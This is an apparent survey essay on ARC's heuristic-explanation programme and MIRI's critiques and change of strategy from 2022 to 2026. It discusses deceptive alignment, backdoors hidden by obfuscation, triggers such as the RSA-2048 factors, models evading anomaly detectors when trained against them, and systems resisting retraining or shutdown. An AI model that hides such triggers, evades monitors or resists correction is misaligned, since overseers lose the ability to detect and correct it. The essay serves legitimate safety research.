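Tracking groups of three would fix this example but not a longer one. Arrange 300 signs in a ring and let each y be the product of two neighbours. The product of all 300 y's is again 1 because each x appears twice, yet any 299 of them are completely independent. An estimator that tracked every group of up to 299 values would still answer 0. Checking every combination of signs would also prove that the product is 1, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, while the argument that each x appears twice takes one line. Christiano and his co-authors think that a good explanation should be short as well as convincing, since a proof that checks every case leaves one wondering why all the cases worked out. They could not yet say exactly how to measure this.

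ARC's best attempt at an estimation method uses an argument to specify which correlations are worth tracking and treats everything else as independent. But it sometimes gives impossible answers, such as a probability outside 0 to 1 or a negative average for the square of a real number.

Such mistakes could matter a great deal for safety. In Hilton's example, the failure rate of one in a billion depended on the three neurons firing independently. If two of them always fired together, the rate would be one in a million, and an estimator that missed this correlation would understate it a thousandfold.

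### Why not just run it and count?

For the three signs, running the calculation is quicker than making a heuristic argument. A thousand random trials would all give 1, so anyone would conclude that the average is close to 1. Christiano and his co-authors agree that trials can be more convincing than a heuristic argument, because there is no risk of having overlooked a key consideration. They still want an argument, for two reasons.

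One reason is that random trials can't practically measure the probability of very rare events. SHA-256 is a standard hash function that turns any input into 256 bits. If we treat the inputs to each of its steps as independent, each output bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a random input gives all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. Telling that apart from 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ random trials. For many circuits, a heuristic argument can tell such probabilities apart in exponentially less time. Trials can also be impractical because a system is too large. To predict where 15 pool balls will be after 20 seconds, we can treat the balls as independent and follow a description of a single ball, which takes four numbers instead of 60. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of balls, so the same method would work for 10²⁰ gas molecules.

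The other reason is understanding. Running a program a thousand times gives the same evidence even if someone has made its code unreadable. A short proof or heuristic argument has to identify the structure that produces the result. Mechanistic anomaly detection needs that structure, since developers who know only that the diamond usually looks safe can't tell whether it looks safe for the usual reason this time. Christiano and his co-authors call the arguments they want deductive, because they reason forwards from the definition of a computation, and call sampling inductive, because it reasons backwards from results. They could not turn this distinction into a definition either.

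The programme also assumes that an explanation exists. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1, and mathematicians took many decades to find a heuristic reason. Christiano and his co-authors conjecture that every such regularity has one. As evidence, they sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously. ARC later called a closely related assumption the no-coincidence principle. According to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, heuristic explanations can work in the worst case only if every possible behaviour has one. Number theory gives little guidance about another case the overview raises, that of parameters that merely match some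 average in the data, as when a chess program learns how much a queen is worth in pawns.

### Estimators compared with logical inductors

Logical induction, which MIRI had published six years earlier, also assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. Christiano and his co-authors cite it among several methods that do this for sentences of logic. They write that these methods mostly aim at coherence and at learning from examples, so that a reasoner who has seen a pattern hold for 1, 2, 3 and so on eventually predicts the next case. Such a reasoner would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture on first meeting the argument about 1/(ln N)², because it would come to trust such arguments only after seeing that they lead to good predictions. Christiano and his co-authors say that people are in the same position and use heuristic arguments because these have worked before.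 They think formal theories of learning may help clarify what standards an estimator should meet, but they don't regard those theories as estimators.

If a logical inductor set a price each day for the claim "the product in calculation n is 1", over a long series of calculations like the one with three signs, the price would eventually approach $1 because the pattern is easy to recognize. But nothing guarantees a sensible price for the three-sign calculation today. A heuristic estimator works on a single calculation, and its answer should move from 0 to 1 as soon as it receives the argument that each x appears twice.

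The two also have different uses. MIRI wanted to know how an ideal reasoner's beliefs should develop, as part of a theory of agents, while ARC wanted a tool people could use on a particular network, whether or not anything in that network resembles reasoning. Christiano and his co-authors say they are mainly interested in reasoning about neural networks, and do not expect heuristic arguments to describe how the networks themselves reason.

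ARC's aim was more useful for checking a real system, but MIRI had made more progress. Garrabrant and colleagues had an exact definition and an algorithm that satisfied it, though the algorithm was impractical. ARC had a list of properties it wanted an estimator to have, but it had no example with all of them and did not yet know whether one was possible.

The paper also briefly discusses MIRI's old question about self-trust. Löb's theorem prevents a proof system from trusting its own proofs in general. Christiano and his co-authors suggest that if a heuristic estimator is given the information that a good argument for X exists, but not the argument itself, it could treat this as some reason to believe X. It would not have to accept the rule "if there is an argument for X, then X is true", so the theorem doesn't seem to apply. They describe this part of the paper as speculation and advise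 most readers to skip it. The idea resembles the probabilistic principle that Christiano worked on at MIRI in 2013, which also avoided a paradox by requiring slightly less than certainty.

### What ARC still lacked at the end of 2022

In November 2022 the Alignment Research Center was spending about a third of its research time on formalizing heuristic arguments and another third on using them to detect anomalies. Christiano thought that a different notion of explanation might also work, and mentioned causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. He wanted other researchers to try the idea on existing networks, starting with backdoors, hidden triggers deliberately trained into a model. He argued that existing models pose real anomaly detection problems but not yet hard cases of ELK.

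The remaining theoretical problem was finding explanations. Even with a perfect definition of an explanation, a person or program would have to find one for a network with billions of parameters. Christiano thought this looked quite difficult and that there was a good chance it would prove impossible, by this plan or any other. He remained optimistic partly because, in the cases where his ideas for finding explanations failed, gradient descent might be unable to learn an honest reporter even from correct labels, in which case every approach to ELK would fail there. He also wrote that if finding explanations turned out to be the only obstacle, ARC would have reduced ELK to "a purely algorithmic problem".

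## 2022 to 2025: objections to ARC's approach and its first tests

While ARC was still working out what counts as an explanation, MIRI's leaders argued that research like ARC's would miss the central difficulty. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect smarter-than-human AI to kill everyone, and in July Soares published an assessment of other researchers' plans. Over the next three years ARC produced its first experiment and more theory. Critics who knew its work well then raised a different doubt, about whether anyone could find the explanations it wanted.

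### Whether good behaviour survives a jump in ability

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without the textbook, they would have to learn by trial and error, but they could not learn from an error that killed everyone.

Much of his list concerns the difference between training and use. Developers have to train a system while it is too weak to be dangerous, and its good behaviour then has to last once it is powerful. He expects abilities to carry over better than aims, because training corrects false beliefs when they lead to failed predictions but does not correct an aim that fits every training case and differs from the intended one elsewhere. He also thinks many problems will not show up until late. If deception first appears at about the midpoint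 of these problems, about half of the problems of aligning a superintelligence would first appear after the system had become able to hide them.

Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, asks whether each plan deals with the "sharp left turn", the moment when an AI's abilities outrun its alignment. He presents the plan based on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) through an imaginary version of Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, and warns that he may have misunderstood it. As he describes it, developers train a reporter alongside the AI. When the reporter reveals that the AI has begun to consider deception, a third system brings the deception out during training so that gradient descent can remove it. The plan assumes that gradient descent can decode any intelligence it can create.

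Soares doubts that the AI's most important gains will come from gradient descent. People get most of their technology from culture rather than from their genes, and an AI might similarly gain abilities in ways that leave developers nothing to correct. He also expects the AI to develop concepts that the reporter can't interpret. He imagines scientists who scan mammals' brains throughout evolution and understand the visual cortex fairly well by the time primates appear. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the scientists can no longer make sense of the scans. A reporter that could interpret the new concepts would itself have to be very capable, so developers would need some way to keep it honest as its own abilities jumped.

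Soares was not much more hopeful about MIRI's own research. He thought Garrabrant and a few others MIRI supported were at least working on the right problem, but would need a century to understand minds well enough to align them if they continued at the previous decade's pace.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts much of this. He thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, and that at some level of ability a very wide range of motives would produce good behaviour in training. But he disagrees that a system's good behaviour will have to carry over from low intelligence to high in a single step, because developers will probably keep training systems as they become more capable. He agrees that people must get alignment right the first time it is critical, but he expects them to learn a lot from earlier failures.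 For example, they can study deception in advance, and if they solve it, they can go on to study whatever the deception was hiding.

Christiano also says that the ELK report describes at least ten difficulties as serious as the twenty or so technical ones on Yudkowsky's list, and that about half of them are also on that list. One concerns the penalty on computing time, which had looked like a promising way to favour honest reporters. Suppose the AI answers questions by first searching for a method and then using it, and the search takes longer than running the method. The AI can then save time overall by using a slow method that is quick to find, so the penalty no longer favours the methods that developers wanted. This is a problem about an optimizer, and ARC found it by analyzing a proposed algorithm, as Christiano had predicted.

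Christiano answered Soares's two objections separately. ARC asks how to find a good reporter after a single small step of gradient descent, given a good one before it, so the reporter never has to decode a finished alien mind from scratch. ARC also considers ways an AI could go beyond its training, such as longer chains of valid deduction or continued trial and error once it is in use. Christiano thought some of these posed real problems but none was fatal. He asked Soares to describe a particular computation that a reporter could not follow, and said the sharp left turn was too vague to help with this.

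Wentworth objected that putting a problem into concrete form may be the hardest part of it, so someone who works only on concrete cases might never reach the hardest part. Christiano thought this was like telling a cryptographer who is defending against a known attack that the real danger is unknown attacks. Another commenter pointed out that Christiano was asking MIRI's leaders for concrete problems while they were asking him for concrete solutions.

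Christiano's request was reasonable, because researchers can't design anything to meet an objection that is never made specific. However, his step-by-step reporter works most clearly for what a system learns through gradient descent. If the system learns something important while in use, by reading or by running its own experiments, there is no training step for the reporter to follow. Developers would need another way to keep the reporter up to date.

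### ARC's plan and its first experiment

By 2024 ARC had a more definite account of how its projects fitted together. Its overview puts "heuristic explanations" at the base of the plan. These resemble the explanations people get from looking inside a network, but ARC wants a mathematical definition so that a computer can find and use them. Developers would use them in two tools. The first, low probability estimation, would estimate how likely a rare output is. Developers could then choose a model for which nobody can explain why it would ever behave catastrophically, even hypothetically. The second tool, whose leading version is mechanistic anomaly detection, would distinguish outputs by the mechanism that produced them. ARC wants to use the tools to keep AI aligned on unfamiliar inputs and to elicit what it knows.

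ARC's first empirical paper was *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), in which Gabriel Wu and Hilton tried low probability estimation on small language models. A language model scores each token (a word or part of a word) as a candidate for the next one, and in this setup it always picks the token with the highest score. Wu and Hilton defined a distribution of inputs exactly and asked how often the model would output a particular token. For some tokens, this probability is too small to estimate by ordinary sampling.

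They compared two kinds of method. Importance sampling starts by searching for inputs that produce the rare token, then draws such inputs more often than they naturally occur and corrects for this. For example, suppose the token comes out on one input in a billion. After the search, inputs that produce it make up 10% of the sample, and each of them is 100 million times as common as before. If each success counts for one hundred-millionth, the estimate is

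0.1 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁹.

Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of a rare token without finding an input that produces it. It fits a probability distribution to the scores that the model calculates on ordinary inputs, then works out how much of that distribution lies where the rare token would have the highest score. Suppose the gap between the token's score and the highest other score follows a bell curve, with the token 6 points behind on average and a standard deviation of 1. The token then has the highest score about one time in a billion, and 10,000 ordinary inputs are plenty to estimate the average and the spread. But the estimate depends on the far end of the curve, where the sample has little or no data. If a separate mechanism produces the token on one input in a million, the true rate is about a thousand times higher than the estimate, and 10,000 inputs have only a 1%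 chance of including such a case.

Both methods beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, the method closer to ARC's theory. David Matolcsi, then a researcher at ARC, regards this as a negative result for ARC's methods. ARC replies that searching for bad inputs still fails in some theoretical cases, such as a network that contains a hash function. These cases motivated the research, but the experiment did not include them. The experiment therefore shows that extrapolation can sometimes work when ordinary sampling fails. It gives no evidence about whether extrapolation works when a search for bad inputs fails. By 2025 Hilton and his colleagues had moved to theoretical work on simpler networks.

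### Backdoors, and what cryptography rules out

ARC treats backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which the hidden trigger corresponds to signs that training is over. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Xu study this as a game. An attacker starts with a function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and must produce a second function from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the first almost everywhere else. The defender then tries to detect the trigger when it appears as an input. A class of functions is defendable if the defender can succeed with high enough probability.

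The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. Suppose the altered function differs from the original on one input in a million. The defender picks 1,000 random inputs, labels them with the altered function, and trains a new function on the labels. There is a 99.9% chance that none of the 1,000 is affected, in which case all the labels match the original function's answers. If the new function matches the original on 99% of inputs, it will almost always match it on the trigger too, since the trigger was also chosen at random. The altered function gives a different answer there, and the mismatch reveals the attack. Christiano and his co-authors prove that if a computer can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples, it can also efficiently defend that class.

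The converse is false, because some classes of functions are easier to defend than to learn. The paper's example is decision trees, which are functions that ask a sequence of yes-or-no questions. In the simplest case, where all inputs are equally likely, the defender can follow a suspicious input down the tree and check whether it ends in a branch that random inputs hardly ever reach. The backdoor has to be in such a branch because it changes the function's answers on so few inputs. The defender therefore does better by examining how the function works than by learning it from examples, and ARC hopes explanations will provide this kind of advantage.

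For the class of all reasonably small circuits, the defender loses if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This cryptographic technique scrambles programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled program came from. An attacker can use it to hide a backdoor that no efficient defender will detect, so no efficient general method can take any finished program and find its hidden triggers.

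This limits what ARC can hope to do with a network that someone else has already trained. It is less clearly a problem for ARC's plan to build the explanation alongside the network during training, which would avoid having to unscramble a finished network. There is also no evidence that gradient descent would scramble a network this way by itself. The analogy with deceptive alignment is also weaker in one respect, because a deceptive AI could choose its own trigger instead of having to accept a random one.

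### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's own plan still depends on the no-coincidence principle, the assumption that there is always an explanation to find. ARC took up the mathematician Timothy Gowers's question of why mathematicians sometimes believe unproved statements. In 2025 Neyman turned the principle into an exact claim about reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input.

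A reversible circuit C turns 3n bits into 3n bits. It has property P(C) if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. For n = 10, there are 2²⁰ inputs ending in ten zeros, or about a million. If C scrambles its inputs like a random function, each output has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so there should be about 1,024 such cases. The chance of finding none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴. It would therefore be an enormous coincidence for a circuit to have the property unless something in its structure is responsible.

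Neyman's conjecture is that there is a checking program V, which takes a circuit C and a string π, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

- For every C that has the property, some π of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The string π serves as an explanation. It can be weaker than a proof because V is allowed to accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as it rejects nearly all random ones. This matters because most computer scientists doubt that every true claim of this kind has a short proof.

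For a neural network, the corresponding claim would be that if it never misbehaves on a vast number of inputs, there is a short reason why. Nobody has proved or refuted Neyman's conjecture. A proof would show that such reasons exist for one family of circuits, but not how to find them.

Matolcsi reports a possible counterexample to the more general belief that every surprising fact in mathematics has a fairly simple explanation. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. The Hadamard conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but nobody at ARC could find a simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to the view that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed, which Matolcsi finds an awkward basis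 for an alignment plan.

### Whether anyone can find the explanations

Dmitry Vaintrob, who came to neural network research from mathematics, thought ARC's plan relied too much on one idea. He agreed that it is useful to ask which parts of a system can be treated as independent, but he saw no evidence that better independence assumptions would lead to a good theory of neural networks. He compared the plan to the physicist Stephen Wolfram's belief that all of physics will follow from simple programs called cellular automata, since Wolfram can also draw a diagram in which great discoveries follow from his favourite idea.

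Vaintrob thought neural networks, like the materials physicists study, were probably special in ways nobody yet understood. He wanted ARC to try its assumptions on real systems and revise them. For example, ARC had no guess about which independence assumption would pick out the random texture of a cat's fur inside a network that draws cats.

Hilton called this probably the best critique ARC had received since it began this work, and did not claim to rebut it fully. He described four increasingly specific versions of ARC's approach. He was comfortable defending the broadest, but thought the narrowest was probably too specific and that ARC had focused on it too much in the past. One reason he gave for wanting a mathematical theory was that researchers who explain networks by informally describing what each part does had so far done little to beat simpler methods at practical tasks. Vaintrob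 replied that this was too demanding a test for a young science, since by the same standard Darwin would have got no credit until somebody used his ideas to breed better crops.

ARC and Vaintrob disagreed most about assumptions. ARC avoids relying on facts about today's networks. Vaintrob preferred a theory with robust assumptions to one with none. He pointed out that some of the most useful assumptions in physics still hold when the system changes slightly, so training could not easily make a network violate assumptions of this kind. This is a real alternative to ARC's worst-case method. But ARC would want an argument that a particular assumption still holds in a system under pressure to hide what it is doing, and Vaintrob did not offer one for any specific property.

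Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, criticized its approach in three posts published in 2025. He left because he had stopped believing in ARC's plan. He puts its chance of fully succeeding at about zero, and says his colleagues usually estimated 10–20%.

1. ARC wants a computer to find the explanations, using a score for their quality, while the network trains. People would not need to understand them.
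2. Some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. When GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama", the reason is a man's name and the history of the United States. The explanation has to accept such facts as given. ARC calls them empirical regularities.
3. It can't accept too much as given. If "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" counts as a brute fact about the data, the explanation will never reveal that the model is only pretending.
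4. The score therefore has to direct effort to the right questions, and to nothing else. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. If the score rewards finding the connection, the search may waste its time rediscovering Newton's theory. Searching for everything the model doesn't know could take far more computation than training it.
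5. ARC's answer is that the explanation needs to know only as much as the model knows. Matolcsi spent a year trying to understand what this means and could not.

When a network uses a search engine, its success depends on web pages that the explanation can't contain. Other explanations rest on somebody's purpose. Matolcsi, for example, expects to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and their job is to fill the shelves. An explanation of an AI that hires people will need steps like this. But "the AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" applies equally to an honest guard and to a thief who has tampered with the camera. Matolcsi saw no principle for deciding when such a step is acceptable. Under MIRI's account, a theory of agents would have to supply that principle, so ARC may still need part of the theory it had put off.

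ARC often simplified the problem by assuming that it had a trusted but very slow AI and wanted to detect when a fast, untrusted one would give a different answer. In his second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi doubts that this helps. Suppose the untrusted AI is a neural network that plays chess well, and the trusted one searches every possible line of play to the end. They often choose the same move, but he could not imagine how anyone would match the network's internal steps to parts of that enormous search.

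One commenter defended the idea of scoring explanations, arguing that gradient descent already memorizes some facts and derives others from general principles, without being told which to do. A score would only have to follow the same choices, and no network would memorize "the model is deceptive" as it memorizes "Obama". Matolcsi answered that networks learn what helps their performance, whereas the explanation has to account for deception in particular, which doesn't help performance, while ignoring many other things that don't help either.

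After talking with colleagues, Hilton conceded that ARC could not avoid empirical regularities in any realistic application, because people train realistic models on real data. He still expected the problem of empirical regularities to become clearer once ARC had a working notion of explanation, and thought ARC should work on both to some extent. Meanwhile, ARC was studying small networks that do exact tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list, where everything has an explanation in principle. Matolcsi said he would be extremely impressed if one method explained several such networks that did different tasks.

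### Whether good explanations would make AI safe

Some objections would apply even if ARC found the explanations it sought. One, which Christiano had already recognized, is that anomaly detection may raise false alarms, flagging a new kind of successful defence just as it flags tampering. Matolcsi expected this to happen constantly, perhaps whenever a robber used an unfamiliar kind of drill.

ARC's proposed solution relies on half-finished tampering leaving inconsistent evidence. If an honest AI takes only half of its planned actions to guard the diamond, a robber may get it, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. If a dishonest AI tampers with only half of the cameras, they will disagree. Developers could therefore remove parts of a plan, predict what the cameras would show, and reject the plan if the predicted images conflict. However, an honest AI that defends the cameras against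 a robber's tampering would also fail this test, because removing half of its defences would leave some cameras showing false images. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

Deceptive alignment is a harder case. When a deceptive AI turns on its developers, it may be acting for the same reason as always, to gain power in the long run. The test misses the betrayal if "the usual reason" covers this long-run purpose, but if it covers only the immediate strategy, the test may also flag harmless changes of strategy. Christiano had relied on being able to separate the model's strategy from its beliefs about the inputs, and Matolcsi did not see why a suitable dividing line had to exist.

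Low probability estimation depends on which inputs developers consider. Matolcsi imagines a model that turns dangerous when a request is extremely untrue, extremely unkind and extremely unnecessary. As with Hilton's three neurons, an estimate that treats these properties as independent will be far too low if they tend to occur together. But this correlation comes from the people who write requests, so an explanation of the model need not include it. ARC accepts this and asks only that the estimate be as good as the model's implicit expectations. That might be enough to catch an AI that is waiting for a signal it expects to see, but it would not help an ordinary developer predict how often a model will go wrong by accident.

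Developers could also use the estimate as a training signal, without treating it as a true probability. They would look for kinds of input with high estimated risk and train the model until the estimate falls. Matolcsi thought a simple version of this was promising, but he gave a counterexample to the ambitious version, which comes from Christiano. An AI decides to behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number too large for anyone to factor today. Someone will eventually factor it, and the AI will recognize the answer. Any distribution that developers write in advance will give the right factors only a minute probability, so the estimated risk will be minute too, and training against it will have no noticeable effect. Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

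MIRI's list also includes the objection that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts makes those thoughts rarer but also makes the remaining ones harder to detect. This is a serious objection for ARC, which intends its estimates to be good enough to train against. The estimates would have to stay accurate even as gradient descent favored models that produce low ones. Yudkowsky adds that even a perfect reading of a moderately capable system would not show anyone how to build a stronger one that is safe.

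Hilton replied that ARC's best case did not depend on either application as ARC had described it. He thought the most valuable goal was a formal theory of heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks, because such a theory, like a complete account of a network's workings, would probably be useful for something. This is a good reason to do the research, but it is a much weaker claim than that the research would solve alignment. Hilton still counted false alarms and tiny estimates lost in the noise among the objections that worried him most, and said Christiano believed that ARC could resolve them.

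ARC also needs a definition of the outputs it wants to prevent. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers using a second model as a catastrophe detector, but notes that a smarter model could fool it. A later ARC description of the plan lists "something to align to" as a separate ingredient. This must be an exact mathematical function, possibly a very slow one, that scores a model's outputs or the states of the world they lead to. Developers could use an estimator to predict how often a network will score badly on that function, but they would still have to make sure the function captures what people want.

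## 2024 to 2026: the study of agents after MIRI changed course

MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations researchers in June 2024. When Matolcsi argued in 2025 that ARC's explanations might need steps about what an AI wants, MIRI no longer had a team working on such questions. Its leaders thought nobody would answer these questions in time, though they did not call them the wrong questions. They had come to see an international halt to AI development as more promising.

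### Why MIRI stopped

From 2017 to 2020 MIRI focused mostly on a new line of research that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed". MIRI reports in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it spent the next two years looking for better plans. It kept supporting the agent foundations team but did not try to expand it. During 2023 it settled on three objectives: to win an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, to explain the danger to a wide audience, and to continue some research. It expected research to rank below the other two.

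One reason was that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected. They now found it more plausible that people could build world-destroying AI with few or no new algorithms. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers that autumn, the median estimate put artificial general intelligence nine years away. Soares had guessed in 2022 that Garrabrant and others like him would need a century at their existing pace.

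The other reason was that the public and policymakers took the warnings more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

Soares and Yudkowsky went further and argued that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They proposed first enhancing human minds, for example by uploading them to computers, and leaving alignment to the smarter people who result. Their colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote to the same document. She thought research was what MIRI did best in the long run, and that its experience with agent foundations could help it produce theoretical frameworks for regulators.

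MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) calls "broad public communication and policy change" the new top priority. In its communications strategy that May, MIRI said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide. Two weeks later, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June to work independently. According to the announcement, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's legal umbrella.

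In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He planned to continue the research and asked readers to fund him directly. He also criticized MIRI's secrecy. Researchers there had assumed that something would happen if they came up with a good enough idea, but it was never clear to him what. He thought secrecy also slowed the work by depriving researchers of outside feedback.

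In the comments on the strategy update, one reader questioned whether the record justified so much pessimism, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original lines of attack on alignment and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century similarly spent decades looking for the ether because they all assumed absolute rest existed, and then Einstein's work quickly changed the field. This is a good reason not to call the problem unsolvable, but a weaker reason to expect a solution within nine years, since nobody can schedule such a breakthrough.

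### Systems that developers grow

MIRI's public case since then contains almost none of its earlier mathematics. MIRI posted *The Problem* on its website in February 2025 and on the forum LessWrong that August. Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared in September. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's main claim is that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it.

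MIRI's 2014 agenda asked how an idealized agent should reason. *The Problem* starts instead from useful work and argues that systems able to do it will be agents. Unexpected obstacles keep disrupting plans, so a system that finishes long tasks must be good at finding another way and disposed to keep trying. MIRI considers this essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which did more long-term planning than its predecessors and also acted more tenaciously.

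The danger follows if the goal is wrong. Suppose a system pursues goal 1 and its developers want to retrain it to pursue goal 2. The system judges every option by how well it serves goal 1, so retraining and shutdown almost always score badly. This is the shutdown problem from the 2014 agenda, and MIRI now says to expect it from ordinary commercial development.

The argument is stronger for persistence within a task than for a lasting aim. Stockfish counters its opponent's moves, but it never tries to stop anyone from closing the program, because its calculations cover only the board. A system that runs a business would have to take account of people who might switch it off. It might still treat each assignment separately, as a contractor does, with no aim that outlasts the job. MIRI says only that persistent pursuit of particular targets is a strong default.

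MIRI argues that the goal would be wrong because developers grow AI systems rather than design them. The book's second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and its online *Resources for Chapter 2* explain that AIs are computer code but violate many assumptions people make about machines. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares tied his prediction to methods like today's and to "the current understanding or lack of understanding" of AI.

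This is close to Christiano's view that the incomprehensibility of neural networks is at the root of the problem. But ARC thinks a computer might build an explanation of a network as the network grows, which would let people predict a system they had grown. MIRI also objects that developers have no method for putting a chosen goal into a network, and an explanation of the resulting network would not give them one.

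Suppose ARC succeeds, and its estimator shows that a new model will act catastrophically on one input in 10,000. ARC would have developers train the model until the estimate falls. MIRI's objection to training against a detector also applies to the estimator, since training could leave the dangerous reasoning that the estimator misses. On this view, the estimator is useful mainly as a reason to stop. The disagreement is therefore about whether the estimate can stay accurate while developers train the model to lower it, which is a narrower question than whether networks can be understood.

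A review on the website Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The claim that AIs are grown bears mainly on the first question. It shows that developers can't currently check what a system is pursuing, but not that the system is pursuing the wrong thing. For that, MIRI relies on the comparison with evolution, which Christiano had already accepted as evidence that the problem exists, though he thought it gave little evidence about how hard the problem is.

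### Theorems without experiments

Researchers outside MIRI continued the mathematical study of agents and had to defend it without MIRI's backing. Alex Altair, for example, defended it in *Agent foundations*, which was online by August 2025. People often ask researchers in his field what experiments they plan, but he finds it hard to see how any experiment would help. He spends his time reading mathematics, thinking, and trying to state and prove theorems.

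His reason is that the field studies extremely powerful agents, which do not exist yet, so nobody can experiment on them. Building one for the purpose could be fatal. He does not think experiments on existing models would help either, because those models don't display what he wants to understand. In most sciences, people observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. With AI, he says, people already know the laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms that developers write. They don't know which phenomena will result, such as how many of these systems will come to seek power as a means to other ends.

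Altair compares the theory of agents to the theory of computation. Archimedes could not have worked out the theory of computation, because nothing in his experience pointed towards the idea of a computing machine. But Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have done it, without knowing about transistors, if they had thought the world depended on it. He suspects Turing did not settle any difficulty in his 1936 paper by experiment. Altair thinks researchers have similarly had enough experience of agents, including other people, to work out the theory by thinking.

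In a long comment, a reader who does not work on AI safety objected that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger amount that never did. The reader added that computation may be unusual in having such a neat formal theory, so the comparison assumes what Altair needs to show. The reader also argued that people and current AI models are agents we can already study, and saw no reason to expect a theory that applies to neither to apply to the first powerful AI. The reader most wanted such a theory to explain in which respects real systems do and do not behave like agents, which is a question that calls for data.

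Someone replied with a list of ideas that began as thought, including Einstein's on simultaneity, Galileo's on relative motion, information theory and Turing machines. They added that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that a few successes like those on the list may account for a large share of scientific progress. The critic answered that scientists kept those ideas only after checking them carefully against observation.

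The critic has the stronger argument on one point. Altair says existing models don't show the phenomenon, but MIRI cites o1's tenacity as an early form of it. If MIRI is right, researchers can already test some claims about agents on systems that are safe to run. Altair's comparison also has a limit that matters for safety. Turing's theory established what computers in general can and cannot do, but researchers need other tools to find out how often a particular program will fail, which is the kind of question ARC asks about networks.

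### Whether people are confused about agency

MIRI had justified agent foundations as a way to resolve confusion, and "we are confused about agency" became a common phrase among its supporters. *We are confused about agency*, a post by a researcher in the field, questions the phrase and suggests that people use it partly to show they belong to the group. They usually offer it as a reason to delay AI until certain mathematics is finished, but it is unclear who "we" are. If "we" means everyone, the speaker would need to know a great deal of statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory to be sure that nobody in those fields understands agents.

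The author is about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong word, and suggests that agency may be like life. Biologists know general principles of life, such as evolution, but also a great variety of mechanisms that no single formula covers. On this view, research should start from particular confusions that affect safety, such as how a learning system could store what it knows in a form that people can read, or what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

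One commenter answered that the phrase was never meant to deny that a theory exists. The existing theory is expected utility maximization, and the commenter thinks it has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better one can be found. In the commenter's view, people should look for the clearest anomalies, whether or not they seem relevant to safety. The commenter adds that a physicist before Einstein could also have said that many equations used space and time successfully and that it was best to work on practical problems.

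A small invented bet shows the kind of anomaly involved. For $2, an agent can buy a ticket that pays $10 if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. An ideal expected utility maximizer already knows the digit, and buys the ticket only if it wins. A real agent doesn't know. If it buys without calculating, it expects to lose a dollar:

0.1 × $10 − $2 = −$1.

If it first spends c dollars' worth of computing time to find the digit, and then buys only a winning ticket, it expects

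0.1 × ($10 − $2) − c = $0.80 − c.

So the agent should calculate when c is less than 80 cents. But finding that out took a sum, which also took time. Working out whether that sum was worth doing raises the same question again, and expected utility theory does not specify where to stop.

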